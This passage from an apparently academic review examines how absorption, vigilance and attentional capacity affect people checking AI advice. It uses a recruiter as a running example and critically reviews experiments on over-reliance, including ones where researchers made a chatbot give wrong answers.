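To test the reconciliation, researchers would need to measure, in the same people, how absorbed they are, how hard the work feels and how much attention they have left. More absorbed people should report less effort but react more slowly to an unrelated signal, such as the vibration that White and colleagues used. The available studies each cover part of this test.

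In *Neurophysiological Correlates of Cognitive Absorption in an Enactive Training Context*, Léger, Davis, Cronan and Perret (2014) had 36 student trainees run a company in ERPsim, the simulation that Shah and Soror later used. They recorded skin conductance, heart rate, variation in heart rate and two kinds of brain wave. The trainees' skill and the task's difficulty explained 16% of the variation in absorption, and adding the five bodily measures raised this to 34%. Overall, more absorbed trainees were more relaxed and less vigilant.

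The relaxed state fits the claim that absorbed work feels easy. The low vigilance could mean that trainees had stopped monitoring their surroundings because they were fully focused on the simulation, or that they weren't working very hard. Bodily signs of relaxation can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't show where attention went. Absorption was also significantly related to the training outcome, but learning to run a simulated company is different from noticing that software has given bad advice.

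An earlier pilot study linked absorption to arousal rather than calm. Léger, Davis and colleagues (2010), in *Psychophysiological Measures of Cognitive Absorption*, followed four corporate trainees through nine rounds of the simulation over two days. The trainees felt more immersed when their skin conductance had fluctuated more over the preceding five or ten minutes. Léger and colleagues suggest that solving problems may have caused these fluctuations. The pilot is too small to overturn the later finding, but absorbed people may well be calm during some parts of a task and aroused during others.

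*Behavioral and EEG Correlates of Flow* (2016), a preprint about video games, comes closer to showing lower effort and reduced spare attention together. Players responded more slowly during flow, which the authors interpret as a sign that players had to reallocate their attention. Alpha waves also grew stronger, which on a simple reading means that the players were working less hard even though they had less attention available for other things. However, the authors think the alpha increase may be related to reward, which would fit the idea that absorbed work feels light because it is pleasant.

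Absorption, which White and colleagues did not measure, could also help explain why their students reacted more slowly with Gemini. The reconciliation is coherent and fits these results, but the results come from different people using different software, and all except those from the chatbot experiment concern games and business simulations from before generative AI.

### Absorption in the decision and in the tool

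Agarwal and Karahanna define cognitive absorption as involvement with software, but some of their questionnaire items refer to the task. "Using the Web excites my curiosity" is about the software, while "While on the Web, I am immersed in the task I am performing" is about the task. The distinction hardly mattered for the students they surveyed in 2000, because the researchers wanted to know whether the students would keep using the Web. It matters a lot for a recruiter using an AI ranking, who could be absorbed in the software without being absorbed in assessing the candidates.

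Two recruiters might both forget lunch because they are absorbed in their work. One is trying to work out whether a career-changer's experience of running a charity would prepare him for the job. She rereads his cover letter, looks at how the software scored him and asks what it could have missed. Her colleague is perfecting a prompt that makes the chatbot summarise each candidate in exactly three lines. They would give similar answers about losing track of time, ignoring distractions and enjoying themselves, even though she has thought carefully about a candidate and her colleague may not have opened an application all morning.

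A high absorption score means that something held the person's attention, but it could have been the tool rather than the decision. Absorption in the decision probably supports careful thought, because the person keeps working on a difficult question and ignores interruptions. Absorption in the tool can take attention away from thinking carefully and checking the advice.

*An Integration of Cognitive Absorption and Interruption Overload* (Jia, Steelman and Jia, 2023) uses an idea from autism research, the "attention tunnel", to help explain what absorbed people notice. A person in intense absorption is highly aware of whatever is inside the tunnel but barely aware of what is outside, and finds it hard to see the value of anything outside. The paper argues that autistic traits vary continuously across the population, so people without a diagnosis can have milder forms of this experience.

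If absorption narrows attention like a tunnel, an absorbed recruiter may be very good at catching some errors and very bad at catching others. While adjusting the ranking, she might immediately see that two candidates with the same score are in the wrong order, but miss that the software misread one candidate's employment dates, because that error is visible only in the application. This is an inference from Jia and colleagues' theory, as they did not study errors in AI advice.

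*Absorption, immersion, and consciousness*, a chapter on video games and related experiences, makes a similar distinction. Some players keep their full critical capacity and can judge how authentic the game's world is, while others lose themselves in it. The recruiter could likewise treat a chatbot's vivid portrait of a candidate as a description that may be wrong, or she could start to picture the person and forget that she hasn't read his application yet.

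People can be deeply involved in a decision without enjoying it. In *Measuring Cognitive Engagement with Eye-Tracking* (2025), Sankar, Djamasbi and colleagues tested a website for relatives who must decide whether to keep an unresponsive patient alive with machines. The website does not use AI. People making that decision are unlikely to experience flow, so the researchers redefined absorption as being captivated and immersed, whatever the person feels. Agarwal and Karahanna's scale counts enjoyment as part of absorption, so a relative who thought about nothing else for an hour would score lower for not enjoying it.

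Fourteen people read the website's 18 pages in one of two layouts. Sankar and colleagues measured attention by how long people looked at each page, and absorption by pupil size. The two measures were not significantly correlated in either layout (0.13 and 0.17). On one page, a simple diagram showed the choice between prolonging life and keeping the patient comfortable. People looked at it only briefly, but their pupils widened.

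Sankar and colleagues conclude that attention and absorption are separate parts of engagement. Their study supports measuring the two separately, but it doesn't show that a person can have one without the other. They averaged the readings for each page, so the correlations show only that the pages people looked at longest were not the ones where their pupils were widest. Long pages take longer to read, whereas pupils widened most on pages with pictures, including one of a ventilator and some of patients with tubes attached. The widening could reflect distress or differences in screen brightness rather than absorption, even though the researchers kept the room lighting constant.

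### Which parts of the scale matter

Researchers who study absorption often use only part of Agarwal and Karahanna's questionnaire. Jia and colleagues report that one team measured only focused immersion, another measured only losing track of time, and a third measured both. Some critics argue that control and curiosity lead to absorption rather than being part of it. Others would treat enjoyment separately because it is a feeling rather than a way of thinking. Two studies of "absorption" may therefore have measured different things.

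Focused immersion is the dimension most relevant to whether the recruiter has attention left. Enjoyment is a poor measure of this because she can like the software and still read every application. Losing track of time is also ambiguous because an hour can pass quickly whether she spends it on the candidates or on the filters.

The dimensions may even have opposite relationships with performance. In the pilot by Léger and colleagues, trainees reported losing track of time more when profits were lower (a correlation of −0.35) and being more curious when profits were higher (0.36), while enjoyment had no clear relationship with profit. The researchers suggest that low profits made the game more challenging, so time seemed to pass faster. But all four trainees belonged to the same team and shared its results, so the 36 sets of answers correspond to only nine profit figures, too few for firm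 conclusions.

A better questionnaire would ask about the decision and the tool separately. The recruiter could rate how immersed she was in comparing the candidates and how immersed she was in using the software. Her answers would still depend on her memory and on how well she can separate the two, so researchers would also need a record of which applications she opened.

### Absorption and trust in chatbots

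Absorption may also affect how much people believe the software. Balakrishnan and Dwivedi (2021), in *Role of cognitive absorption in building user trust and experience*, studied 410 clients of a property business who had used its website chatbot. The chatbot had three versions, with three, six or nine levels of preset questions on topics such as prices and locations. Each client also dealt with a staff member in person, by telephone or by live chat, and then filled in a questionnaire.

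Clients who reported more absorption also reported more trust (a standardized coefficient of 0.271) and a stronger intention to keep using the technology (0.373). Balakrishnan and Dwivedi interpret these as effects of absorption. But they varied the chatbot and the human contact, not absorption, so clients who already trusted the business may have found its chatbot more absorbing. They also chose respondents from highly responsive clients, who may not be typical.

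They also conclude that dealing with a machine is more absorbing than dealing with a person, because the coefficient for the chatbot was larger (0.247 against 0.171). But the experiment can't show which is more absorbing overall. Every client had dealt with both, and the coefficients compare the effect of a more extensive chatbot with the effect of more direct human contact, which have no common unit.

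If absorption does increase trust, it could discourage checking in two ways. The recruiter would have less attention left to check the software, and she would think it more likely to be right, so checking would seem less worthwhile. Absorption and perceived accuracy would then be parts of the same process. Balakrishnan and Dwivedi's results are compatible with this, but trusting a property company's chatbot is not the same as believing that its answers are accurate. Their main measures covered clients' reported experience, trust and intentions, not whether clients noticed a wrong answer.

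Their chatbot also worked from preset questions and answers, so it was much more limited than a system that can discuss a candidate at length. Sarraf, Kar and Janssen apply absorption theory to newer customer service chatbots, such as ChatGPT, focusing on user experience.

With generative AI, absorption in the tool may be harder to tell apart from absorption in the decision. A student who spent an afternoon absorbed in the Web in 2000 was mostly reading pages that other people had written. A recruiter who spends an hour discussing the career-changer with a chatbot is thinking about him the whole time, and would probably say she was immersed in the decision. But if the chatbot's first answer credited him with a qualification he doesn't have, she may have based every later question on that error without opening his application, where she would have seen the mistake.

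## Where freed mental resources go

A recruiter who spends an hour discussing a candidate with a chatbot may have no attention left to check the candidate's application. A colleague who invites the top eight people on the list without checking their applications has plenty of attention left but doesn't use it. Both may miss the same false qualification.

Suppose a recruiter has 100 units of attention, and choosing candidates without AI takes 80 of them. With an AI doing part of the work, the task takes only 40, which leaves her 60 to spare. The theories differ on what happens to those 60 units.

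### A budget with four outcomes

*attention left over = capacity − task − tool − checking*

| | Capacity | Task | Tool | Checking | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| She checks the AI's advice | 100 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| She withdraws her attention | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| The tool absorbs her | 100 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Her capacity shrinks | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

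Suppose a thorough check takes 50 units of attention. She could still do it if she has withdrawn her attention, but not if she is absorbed in the tool or her capacity has shrunk.

The outcomes also differ if the software breaks down and she has to do everything herself again, which takes 80 units. If she only withdrew her attention, she still has 100. If she was absorbed, she has 100 as soon as she puts the tool aside. If her capacity has shrunk to 60, she is 20 short until it recovers.

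The budget is a way to compare theories, and its units are illustrative because nobody has measured attention in units that can be added up like this. A single total also ignores Wickens's idea that people have separate supplies for different kinds of work. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) goes further and challenges the long-dominant assumption that attention has limited capacity. Its subtitle describes attention as selection instead. If that view is right, people may miss errors because they selected something else to attend to, not because they ran out of capacity.

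### Checking or withdrawing

Oschinsky and Nguyen (2025), in *Cognitive processes while using Artificial Intelligence at work*, describe the outcome employers hope for, in which AI acts as an external memory for routine tasks and frees people for more demanding thinking. At the consulting firm Accenture, for example, marketing teams have AI produce variations of an advertisement so they can concentrate on choosing and refining the best ones. But one of the two authors works at Accenture, and the paper is a research agenda that doesn't measure where the teams' attention goes. Oschinsky and Nguyen also expect AI to create new work, such as interpreting its output and watching for errors.

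This hope depends on capacity staying the same when a task gets easier. *From Driver to Supervisor* (2023), a study of automated driving, describes this view, in which undemanding tasks leave enough resources free and drivers can decide how much of their capacity to use for driving. But according to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review, drivers with little to do often take up other tasks instead of supervising the car. More automation is also associated with slower braking and steering in a sudden emergency.

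The recruiter might likewise answer emails or prepare interviews. That takes her attention away from the decision, but her employer may have bought the software to free her for such work. Checking only the career-changers might take 20 of her 60 spare units, leaving 40 for other tasks.

### Attention that goes to the tool

An absorbing tool can take 50 units of attention, but so can a frustrating one. A recruiter who rewrites a prompt for the sixth time because the chatbot follows only half of it isn't enjoying herself or losing track of time, so she would score low on absorption. Yet she has as little attention left for the candidates as someone who is happily trying out filters.

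Besides absorption, the model by Andrew-Essien and Queiroz includes *cognitive adaptation*, which also uses attention. In cognitive adaptation, people adjust their mental models to use a technology effectively. The recruiter, for example, might work out how the software scores career breaks. She would have less attention for that morning's candidates, but next week she might need only 30 units for a check that used to take 50. She might learn the same thing while playing with the filters, so the attention she gives the tool isn't always lost to the decision.

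Andrew-Essien and Queiroz base the model on theories of cognitive load and coping. They expect task complexity to matter, and the budget suggests one possible reason. If choosing candidates took 95 units without AI, it would still take 55 with it, and the remaining 45 would not be enough for a thorough check even if the tool took up none of them.

The researchers also expect the effects to depend on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. This could explain why the same software engrosses one recruiter and annoys another. But five traits and two outcomes make ten relationships to test, even before comparing simple tasks with complex ones. The researchers would need many participants, and predictions fixed in advance, to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern.

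The model's outcomes are adaptation and absorption, so even a successful test would not show whether absorbed people miss more of the AI's errors. The proposed experiment would be much more informative if some of the AI's advice were wrong and the researchers recorded who noticed.

### Capacity that shrinks

Mark Young and Neville Stanton doubted that automation leaves people with spare attention. Their paper *Automotive automation* (1997) reported early results from a driving simulator in Southampton. Automation reduced drivers' workload, but when it failed, a significant proportion of them could not effectively take back control. If automation had simply freed their attention, they should have had plenty to deal with the failure.

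Young and Stanton (2002) proposed in *Malleable attentional resources theory* that attentional capacity changes with the demands of the task. It shrinks when a task gets easier, so people have too little when the demands suddenly return. In a companion paper, *Attention and automation*, they argue that having too little to do can harm performance at least as much as having too much. Stanton, Young and Walker conclude in *The psychology of driving automation* that automation is unlikely to give drivers any spare capacity. In the example, if the recruiter's capacity is 60, she has 20 units left, the same as without AI.

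To test the theory, Young and Stanton had people drive in a simulator with four levels of automation. They gave the drivers a second task and recorded their eye movements. The important measure was the *attention ratio*:

*attention ratio = correct responses on the second task / time spent looking at it*

Suppose a driver without automation gives 20 correct responses in 40 seconds of looking, a ratio of 0.5 per second. With automation, she gives 36 in 90 seconds, so her total rises but her ratio falls to 0.4. Young and Stanton found lower ratios when automation had reduced the workload, and they interpret this as a sign of reduced capacity.

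A simpler explanation is that a driver who is steering has to get what she needs from a quick glance, while one in an automated car can take her time. A recruiter with a free afternoon also reads applications more slowly than one with a deadline, but that doesn't mean her capacity has shrunk. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* points out that Young and Stanton observed no direct decline in performance on the second task. They found a difference only when they divided correct responses by the time spent looking at it.

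The same paper nevertheless offers some support for the theory. Participants categorised tones while driving, and the researchers measured the P3, an electrical brain response that is larger when people devote more attention to a sound. In earlier research, making a video game easier had increased such responses, presumably because players had more attention left for the sounds. Participants found partly automated driving easier than manual driving, but their P3 responses were smaller when the driving was partly automated.

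This result doesn't fit well with the idea that attention is a fixed budget and that any spare attention automatically goes to whatever else is happening. But participants did just as well on the tones, so they may have had plenty of attention available and not needed it. A smaller brain response indicates only how much attention people gave to the tones, so it can't show how much they could have given.

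The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish shrunken capacity from unused capacity. If a large reward restores performance immediately, the capacity was probably there all along. If performance stays low for a while even though people are trying hard, shrinkage is more plausible. Unless the theory specifies how far and how fast capacity changes, its supporters can attribute any failure to shrinkage and any success to recovery.

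Even if the theory is right about drivers, it may matter less for recruiters. A driver may have only seconds to respond when the automation fails, while a recruiter can usually take several minutes to get back into a difficult application. She is more likely to have trouble recognising that she needs to, because the software rarely warns her when it misjudges a candidate.

### Whether watching is hard work or boring

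The four outcomes assume that the AI frees 40 units. If the recruiter now has to catch the AI's occasional mistakes, watching for them may use up many of those units. Psychologists call monitoring for rare but important signals *vigilance*.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces experimental research on vigilance to the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. During a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, and psychologists still disagree about why.

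*Overload* theories hold that watching is demanding and uses up attention faster than people can replenish it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed four kinds of evidence for this view. Experiments have compared tasks in which people must remember what a normal signal looks like with tasks in which everything they need is on the screen, and the results support the idea that attention is a limited resource. People rate the workload of watching as high. Ultrasound measurements show brain changes that accompany the decline in performance. People also become more distressed and less engaged, especially when the task is difficult.

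According to *underload* theories, performance declines because the task is monotonous. People get bored, their thoughts wander, and they start responding automatically. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* lists supporting evidence, including a correlation between lapses and thoughts unrelated to the task. In other research, the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, became more relaxed as performance declined. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people sometimes do better when a task is more varied or engaging, even though it demands more of them.

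High workload ratings are weaker evidence for overload than they seem. Early underload theories attributed missed signals to low arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that these theories could not explain why people find watching for signals tiring and stressful. Later theories based on mind-wandering can explain this, because forcing oneself to keep looking at something dull is unpleasant, and people may report that struggle as effort.

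In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tried to separate the theories by interrupting people during a task. In their first experiment, 266 students watched small ovals flash on a screen and pressed a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After two blocks of about 53 seconds each, some students rested for almost two minutes, some looked for a rare letter instead, and the others continued with the ovals. Then all the students did the oval task.

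| Interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Looking for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Carrying on | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of oval apart, regardless of how readily they press the key in general. It improved only after a rest. Changing tasks limited the slowing but didn't restore sensitivity, which suggests that boredom with the ovals wasn't the whole problem. In a second experiment with 521 students, performance was again best after a rest and worst after continuing the same task.

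Helton and Russell argue that watching a countdown during a rest is not obviously less monotonous than looking for letters. But resting students can look away and think about whatever they like, which may relieve boredom as well as fatigue. The differences in sensitivity were also small, and the experiment lasted only a few minutes. It supports the overload explanation for short, intense watching but is weaker evidence about an afternoon spent working with a ranking.

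In other theories, capacity stays constant and the decline comes from how people use it. In the *resource-control* account, people gradually lose control of their attention, which drifts to unrelated thoughts. In the *opportunity-cost* account, people unconsciously compare the benefit of continuing with the value of doing something else, and disengage as the alternatives become more attractive. This resembles the rule for when to check, except that the recruiter weighs the benefit against what they could be doing instead.

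Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence that people become less willing to report a signal even if they can still see it, so part of the decline may not be a loss of attention. A recruiter might notice the overlapping dates late in the day but decide they aren't worth querying. Rest would not help her in that case, but a clear rule on what to query might.

The decline isn't inevitable either. One study found it in easy and difficult tasks but not in moderately difficult ones, although this pattern doesn't always replicate. In a study of mammograms, people's ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline, perhaps because the stakes were much higher than in a laboratory. Peter Hancock has argued that laboratory researchers create the problem by making people keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur in automated driving and military surveillance.

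The dispute between overload and underload theories remains open, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* still describes them as the two main camps. Both can explain why the recruiter misses more errors at four o'clock than at two, but the remedies differ. More work might help if she is bored, but it will make things worse if she is exhausted. In both overload theory and Young and Stanton's theory, she has less capacity than before, because of overuse in the first and underuse in the second.

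### What people who supervise AI report

Workers who supervise AI tools do describe something like overload. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for an article in Harvard Business Review. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call *brain fry*. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

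The strain was greatest among people who had to supervise AI closely. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that these workers put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. An engineering manager said, "I was working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem." In the budget, these people have spent the 60 units on supervision, perhaps of several tools at once, so they haven't rested and haven't necessarily thought more about their decisions.

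This differs from absorption because the people affected don't seem to be enjoying themselves. But Axios reports that the early adopters, who were most excited about the technology, were among those most at risk. A recruiter could start the month fascinated by a new tool, add two more and end it worn out by all three, and a single questionnaire at that point would record only the exhaustion.

The survey can't establish that AI caused the fatigue. To answer yes, people had to accept that AI was the cause. They could also answer yes if they had ever felt this way, whether for one bad afternoon or every day. People who supervise a lot of AI may also have more demanding jobs. The rate was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments, but those jobs differ in much more than their use of AI.

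The survey also may suggest a limit on how many tools people can use productively. Perceived productivity was higher with two tools than with one, peaked at three and was lower beyond four. But how productive people feel is a poor guide to how much they produce, as the speedup illusion shows, so these ratings may not justify The Decoder's subheading, which calls three "the limit". People who use five tools may also have more fragmented jobs than people who use two. As The Decoder notes, all the data are self-reported, and BCG itself advises companies on introducing AI.

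The survey also found that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. The researchers distinguish *burnout*, a state of chronic stress with emotional exhaustion, from the cognitive strain of brain fry. A recruiter might therefore be less burned out because she no longer writes 180 rejection letters, but she could still get a headache from supervising the software that writes them.

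In a daily diary study, *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that employees who used AI frequently during a workday gained more knowledge but also experienced more information overload. The knowledge gain was associated with better performance at the end of the day, while the overload was associated with worse performance and poorer recovery from work. These opposing effects on performance can largely cancel out, so a study that measured only performance might show little effect from AI use.

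Some of the freed attention went to learning and some to coping with extra information. Learning could save attention later if the recruiter now understands a qualification she used to look up. Poor recovery could have the opposite effect and leave her with less attention the next morning, which an attention budget for a single day doesn't show.

Diaries rely less on distant memories than a survey that asks whether something has ever happened, and they let researchers compare different days. But a hectic day could make someone both use more AI and feel more overloaded, without the AI causing the overload. Shao and colleagues also found that openness to experience and positive mood influenced the effects. This gives some support to Andrew-Essien and Queiroz's interest in personality, though for different outcomes. Neither the diary study nor the brain fry survey shows whether the extra effort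 helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

A single experiment could separate the accounts by combining the vibration task and planted errors with separate questions about immersion in the tool and in the decision. Recruiters would work with and without AI, and some would get a large bonus for catching errors. The accounts then make these predictions:

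| Account | Reactions compared with working alone | Planted errors caught | Immersion in the tool | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Slower | Many | Low | Small |
| Withdrawal | Faster | Few | Low | Large |
| Absorption | Slower | Few | High | Small until she puts the tool aside |
| Shrunken capacity | About the same | Few | Low | Small at first |
| Fatigue from watching | Increasingly slow | Fewer over time | Low | Smaller than that of a rest |

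The recruiter's reaction time depends on how many units of her budget are left to notice the vibration. When she works alone, she has 20 left. She has 60 if she withdraws, 10 if she checks or is absorbed, and 20 if her capacity has shrunk.

The students in White and colleagues' study reacted more slowly, which suggests they had not simply disengaged while reading. They could have been checking what they read, absorbed in it, or just busy operating the chatbot.

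A good test of shrinking capacity would be to switch off the AI suddenly, halfway through, and have the recruiters assess equally difficult applications alone. If their capacity had shrunk, then even with a large bonus they should at first do worse than recruiters who had worked alone from the start, and then catch up. If they had only withdrawn their attention, they should do about as well as that group as soon as they started trying. Both groups would need equal practice, because otherwise the recruiters who had worked alone would have an advantage from having practised more.

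The vibrations could affect the results. In *Miles away*, Young and Stanton (2007) found that a second task consistently raised drivers' workload ratings. They did not consider this a problem because it happened in every condition, so the conditions could still be compared fairly. With AI the effect might be less uniform. A vibration could interrupt an absorbed recruiter or keep a bored one awake, and either could make her catch errors she would normally miss. Some recruiters should therefore work without the vibrations, to show whether these change how many errors people catch.

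The bonus also needs to be tested over a longer period, because Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improved vigilance only briefly. A ten-minute experiment could therefore make withdrawal look easier to reverse than it is. Over an afternoon, the same recruiter might check carefully at first, become absorbed in the filters and later stop paying attention. An average across those hours might match none of these stages, so the researchers would have to analyse how each person's reactions and missed errors changed over time.

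## What over-reliance costs

A recruiter who follows an AI system's wrong advice to reject a good applicant makes the same mistake whether she has stopped paying attention or is too absorbed in the software to notice. If she would have rejected the applicant without the advice, the system has done no extra harm. To measure the harm from over-reliance, researchers therefore need to compare people using the system with people working alone, and to control which errors the system makes.

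Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions in advance. They were looking for *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people stay in charge of the reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain, and predict that its fluent answers can stop people from deliberating.

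### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could open a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. About half its answers were wrong. In the other two experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which showed how well they did alone. The shares of correct answers were:

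| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | All puzzles with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | – | – | 51.9% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | – | – | 38.9% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The dashes are there because Shaw and Nave break down the second experiment by how often people used the chatbot. The "about 51%" is the average of the two figures before it.

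In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14. Shaw and Nave emphasise the gap between the two, but the last column matters just as much. In every condition except the one with a bonus and feedback, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone. If *a* is the chatbot's accuracy and people use it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they break even when

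*71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) = 45.8*

which gives an accuracy of about 36%. The figure is so low because people got more than half of these puzzles wrong by themselves. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, so they had more to lose by following a bad system.

### What the 80% figure means

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was set to give wrong answers on some puzzles, and participants could choose whether to open it. They opened it on 52.8% of those puzzles and, when they did, accepted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time, so they accepted a wrong answer from it on about 42% of those puzzles overall.

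In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said that people adopted incorrect answers "over 80% of the time". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes him more precisely, giving about 80% for the first experiment when people used the chat. Across all the experiments, people who opened the chatbot when its answer was wrong accepted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

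Even with the right denominator, the acceptance rate overstates the damage, since some people would have given the same wrong answer alone. The drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate of the damage. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but it can hardly have affected people who didn't open it. If the whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points.

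For every 100 times people opened a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they accepted the answer about 80 times. They would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases, and would probably have been wrong anyway in the other 53 or so. Turning 27 right answers in 100 into wrong ones is still a large effect, though much smaller than "80%" suggests.

The chatbot also made people more confident. At the end of the first experiment, people who worked alone rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 out of 100, and people with the chatbot at 77.0. If we read these ratings as estimates of how many answers were right, people alone overestimated by about 20 points and people with the chatbot by about 26. Chatbot users who had received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

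In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A recruiter who accepts a wrong recommendation and feels sure of it has no reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion, so the mistake is more likely to go uncorrected.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline lowered accuracy by about 14 points without AI and 13 with it. It did not make people more willing to accept wrong answers. When they opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they accepted it 72.3% of the time under the deadline and 74.6% without one. Under the deadline, they also accepted fewer of its correct answers, perhaps because some ran out of time to type them in and unanswered puzzles counted as wrong.

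Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude from their pooled data that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. In this analysis, they count a rejection as offloading only if the person then solves the puzzle. Under the deadline, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected and corrected fell by about 12 points. But about 8 of those points came from people who hadn't surrendered, since they rejected the answer and then ran out of time or couldn't solve the puzzle.

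In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether it was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. However, each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles and would have seen about three wrong answers. The 42.3% therefore includes answers people judged before they had any sign that the chatbot made mistakes. They might have rejected a much higher share after another ten puzzles.

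The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Two other papers suggest that feedback matters more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how much people relied on it for the fifth.

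People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they had not learned which model to trust. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

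Financial incentives have less effect without feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model they used almost always gave a wrong answer.

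In the first experiment, people left 36% of the questions unanswered without AI but only 6% when they could consult it. Among participants with no money at stake, those with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without a bonus rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

Some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the fourth experiment, where they were reminded of this before every question, people with AI available asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. They still answered "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions. Doing so more often would have saved them money, but they had no way of finding out that they needed to. At these average rates, people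 with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

A recruiter is usually in a similar position, because she rarely learns what became of the people she rejected. Paying her for good decisions may make her more careful, but it won't help her find out which of the software's recommendations were wrong.

### Whether accepting an answer means not thinking

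Shaw and Nave define surrender by how little people scrutinise the chatbot's answer, but they identify it from the answer people give. Three people could enter the same number as the chatbot for different reasons. One copies it without thinking, which is surrender. Another works on the puzzle, falls for the tempting answer and then sees the chatbot confirm it. A third reads the chatbot's explanation, considers it and finds it convincing.

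The choice of puzzles makes this problem worse, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were most likely to reach by themselves. The measure also overlooks surrender when the chatbot is right, since people can copy a correct answer with as little scrutiny as a wrong one. And it counts people as having offloaded a puzzle even when they reject the chatbot's answer and solve the puzzle themselves.

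A better test would include some answers that any reader would notice are wrong, such as a ball that costs more than the bat and ball together. People who accept that answer almost certainly haven't thought about it. Those who reject it but accept the tempting wrong answer are probably reading the chatbot's answers without checking them thoroughly.

Questionnaires may not detect very well when people surrender their judgement to an AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, reports that existing survey questions with fixed answers did not detect it. Students described it only in open-ended answers and group discussions, saying they had given up their judgement over what the AI was doing. These accounts can show what surrender feels like, but not how often it happens to people who don't notice it.

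The experiments are also weak evidence that perceived accuracy causes surrender. In the first one, people who trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers, but the researchers measured trust after the puzzles. Using the chatbot may have raised some people's trust, especially if it happened to be right on most of the puzzles they asked about. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers, which could mean they were more inclined to check or better at spotting the mistake.

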